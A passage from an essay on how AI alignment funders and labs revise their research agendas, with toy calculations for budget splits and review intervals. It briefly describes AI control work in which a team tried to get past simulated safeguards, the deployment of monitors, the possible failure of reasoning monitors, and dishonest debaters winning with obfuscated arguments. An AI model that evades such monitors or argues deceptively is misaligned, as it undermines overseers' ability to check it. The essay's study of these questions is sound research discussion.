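The applications changed because, as ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains, progress had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Dual-use AI can do both harm and good. A contained system offers less protection if anyone can get a similar one that isn't contained. The tools remained because they don't depend on this hypothesis. Formal proofs can make a firewall more secure whoever has access to powerful AI.

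Working back from a product therefore helped ARIA identify which parts of the plan had stopped making sense. The new plan is closer to bottom-up research, since ARIA starts with a toolkit and looks for places to use it. That may well be the best use of the remaining money, but containment still matters to developers who test their most capable models in sandboxes, and somebody else may now have to work on it.

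The new plan is also easier to revise. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the updated plan by Dalrymple's successor, Ammann, lists questions that the programme expects to keep revisiting, such as whether to assume that frontier models will "remain reasonably steerable through 2030". In September 2026 ARIA opened a call for security software with machine-checked proofs. ARIA reviews proposals every quarter and may fund none of them. Funded teams work in eight-week cycles.

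### Two revisions in opposite directions

Geoffrey Irving worked at UK AISI from 2024 to 2026, first as a research director and then as chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he recalls that at first about 80% of his technical advice was on safety cases and 20% was on broader matters, such as the statistics of evaluations and how fast AI might progress. By the end, 80% was on broader matters and 20% was on alignment.

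These figures don't show that the institute gave up on safety cases, because they describe one person's time, his job had grown, and the alignment team's agenda itself came from safety case sketches. His account of why the institute split up its Safety Case Team is more informative. For misuse, such as help with biological weapons, developers largely agree on the threat and have safeguards, so government researchers can try to break those safeguards. For loss of control, people disagree about whether the threat is even plausible. When the institute began its research on controlling AI systems, no developer had defences to attack, so one team simulated some and another tried to get past them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors.

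The best method can depend on how far a problem has developed. Researchers can learn a lot from attacking a working safeguard with few resources, and a bottom-up team with the right tools may not need a detailed safety case to choose its next project. Before a safeguard exists, a written argument is one of the few ways to work out what it would have to do.

Irving's next project, Resolution, is a portfolio of research areas. He writes that in alignment "we don't have any single bet that is all that likely to work". In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he lists the initial areas as learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, personas, agent foundations and philosophy, and hopes that a few of them will succeed.

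Google DeepMind's safety team revised its agenda too, but moved towards today's models. Shah and Farquhar explain that the team used to prefer conceptual approaches that might work for superintelligence. It avoided the immediate problems of Gemini, Google's main AI model, because they took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. It now works on them for three reasons:

- Today's models are probably similar to the ones that will first speed up AI research a great deal, so progress on aligning them may carry over.
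- Choices made now may affect later models. For example, models currently reason in readable language, and how developers train them may determine whether this lasts.
- If progress is very fast, a near-future version of Gemini could itself drive AI research, so that version needs to be aligned.

The first reason needs evidence, but Shah and Farquhar present it as their judgement and don't cite a test of it. It is also convenient for Google, which needs Gemini to behave well whatever happens later.

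Resolution's founders also think superintelligence may arrive within a few years, but they chose to invest more in theory because they doubt that results from today's models will still hold once models are better than people at most things. The two groups are partly working towards different endpoints. DeepMind's argument is about models that can accelerate research, while Resolution wants confidence about superintelligence before anyone trains it. Faster progress was a good reason for both to review their agendas, but it didn't determine what the new ones should contain.

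### How much to keep off the list

In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* (2026), which announced a $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project, OpenAI argued for research that falls outside its own plans and would matter "even if today's dominant methods turn out not to scale". Such research is a kind of insurance, so it should be worth more when the main plan is less likely to work.

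A simple calculation shows how this affects the split. Suppose research on the derived list is useful only if the safety argument is broadly right, which has probability *q*, while other research is equally useful either way. Suppose also that returns diminish, so that four times the money produces twice the results. If *x* is the share of the budget spent on the list, the expected benefit is

*qa*√*x* + √(1 − *x*)

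where *a* is how much more the listed research achieves than other research when the argument is right. The benefit is greatest when spending off the list, divided by spending on it, equals 1/(*qa*)². With an invented value of 3 for *a*, the best splits are:

| Chance that the argument is broadly right | Best share for work off the list |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 12% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 20% | 74% |

The share is never zero, because the first few projects off the list are worth more than the last few on it. (If returns didn't diminish, the funder should put everything into whichever kind of research had the higher expected benefit.)

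Nobody knows the value of *a*. If it is 2 instead of 3, the best share at even odds rises from 31% to 50%. The arithmetic therefore gives some support to reserving more when an argument is disputed, but any particular percentage is a judgement. For an argument as contested as debate, reserving a third seems more sensible than reserving a tenth. A funder could estimate *q* by asking several people who don't work on the agenda, and reserve more if they disagree widely.

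The reserve should also be a separate pot of money. If all proposals compete for the same grants, anyone working on a listed problem can cite the list to show that their work is relevant, while someone with an odd result has to argue for it from scratch. The Alignment Project invited unlisted work but didn't announce a fixed share for it. Short time limits, like the ones DeepMind's interpretability team sets for exploratory projects, would reduce spending on the many projects that find nothing.

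### When to redraw the list

A change in capabilities is the best-supported reason to review an agenda, since faster progress led to the changes at ARIA and contributed to those at DeepMind. Neither organisation describes setting a threshold in advance. A team that sets one is less likely to miss the point when its plan stops making sense, and will find it harder to explain the change away.

DeepMind already has most of what it would need for one such trigger. Its researchers argue that a model can't solve a sufficiently hard problem without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor that reads the reasoning should learn something useful. This might not be true of models with a different design, so the team developed a measure called opaque serial depth to estimate how far the argument applies to a new architecture. It then applied these ideas to DiffusionGemma, an experimental model that generates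 text in a different way. If monitoring a model's reasoning stops working, the team expects to rely on AI control, which uses safeguards that work even if the model is misaligned. A funder could ask for the same three things for every major premise: what would show that it had failed, who is checking, and what the team would do next.

Debate research needs a similar trigger. Irving says current models can argue for only a couple of turns before their accuracy decays, whereas people can keep a debate going for hours. Experiments with today's models may therefore miss problems that appear only in long debates. A team could commit to repeating its main experiments once models can debate for, say, 20 turns without losing accuracy.

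A refuted premise should also lead to a review, even if no new model has appeared. In her debate experiments at OpenAI, Beth Barnes had people argue about physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. She found and fixed several ways for the dishonest side to win, then got stuck on obfuscated arguments, which refuted the assumption that an honest debater can point out any flaw. The research list should have changed then, because another round of small fixes was unlikely to help. Work on this problem led years later to prover-estimator debate, though Irving said in 2026 that there was still no good solution.

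Some failures won't set off any trigger, so a team also needs regular reviews. Suppose a project costs £100,000 a month, a review costs £10,000, and each month there is a 5% chance that a premise the project depends on turns out to be false. With a review every *T* months, the team spends an average of *T*/2 months on a pointless project before it notices. The monthly cost of reviews and wasted work is then

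£10,000/*T* + (0.05 × £100,000 × *T*/2)

which is lowest when *T* is two months. If the monthly chance is only 1.25%, the best interval is four months. These figures are invented, but they suggest that an annual review is too infrequent for expensive work whose premises could fail within a year or two. Reviewing too often has a cost of its own, since researchers can't finish anything difficult if their priorities change with every new model.

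### Paying people to find missing premises

A trigger works only for premises that are written down. Finding unwritten premises should be a separate job, because people trying to complete an argument have little reason to look for more gaps in it.

The evidence for this rule comes from a few cases. Outsiders challenged SKB's assumptions about copper, and theorists at other universities found the error in the first version of prover-estimator debate. But Barnes was an insider. Irving, who helped invent debate, had hired her. So a critic may not need to come from another organisation, as long as their job is to find flaws.

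A critic's independence probably matters more after they have found a problem than while they are looking for one. Resolution's founders intend to look for obstacles to alignment as well as solutions, and they chose not to join an AI company partly because obstacles are easier to publicise from outside. ARIA's cybersecurity call similarly separates the group that builds the software from the central partner that attacks it.

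A funder could give two or three people a small fixed budget, let them read every assumption in the safety argument, and judge them by how many important new premises they find. They shouldn't have to propose a project for each premise, since that would push them towards premises they know how to study. The size of the budget is a judgement, but a few weeks of questioning the debate sketch's assumptions about isolation would have cost very little compared with a £27 million fund.

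### Starting from different claims

Sixteen organisations, including governments, charities and AI companies, back the Alignment Project. OpenAI stressed that its grant would pay for more projects without influencing how UK AISI selected them. Sharing an application process is efficient because the backers use the same reviewers and applicants fill in one form, but a mistake in one organisation's priorities can affect how all the backers' money is spent.

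Suppose there are six approaches to alignment, each with a 10% chance of working. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 47%. Now suppose they all depend on the same premise, such as models continuing to reason in readable text. If that premise has a 50% chance of being true, and each approach has a 20% chance of working when it is, each approach still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to 37%. If funders all back the same approach, that chance is 10%.

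Funders should therefore start from different top claims where they can. One could work back from an honest research agent, another from the next training run, and another from the release of a model's weights. Resolution's founders believe that safety research at AI companies has "collapsed into too few total bets", though they have an interest in saying this because they are raising money for an alternative. Nobody has measured how similar the companies' bets are, so this rule relies more on judgement than the other three.

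Diversity also has drawbacks. Irving wants each of Resolution's areas to have enough people to make real progress, which is impossible if a small field divides itself among dozens of arguments. Division also makes it harder for different approaches to fill each other's gaps. Learning theorists, for instance, may be able to work out whether training can reach the equilibria that debate needs. Resolution's founders point out that if separate organisations exchange ideas only every six months, they will have very few chances to help each other in this way before superintelligence arrives. Funders could reduce this problem by publishing their safety arguments with every premise listed, which would also let them see when supposedly different approaches depend on the same premise.
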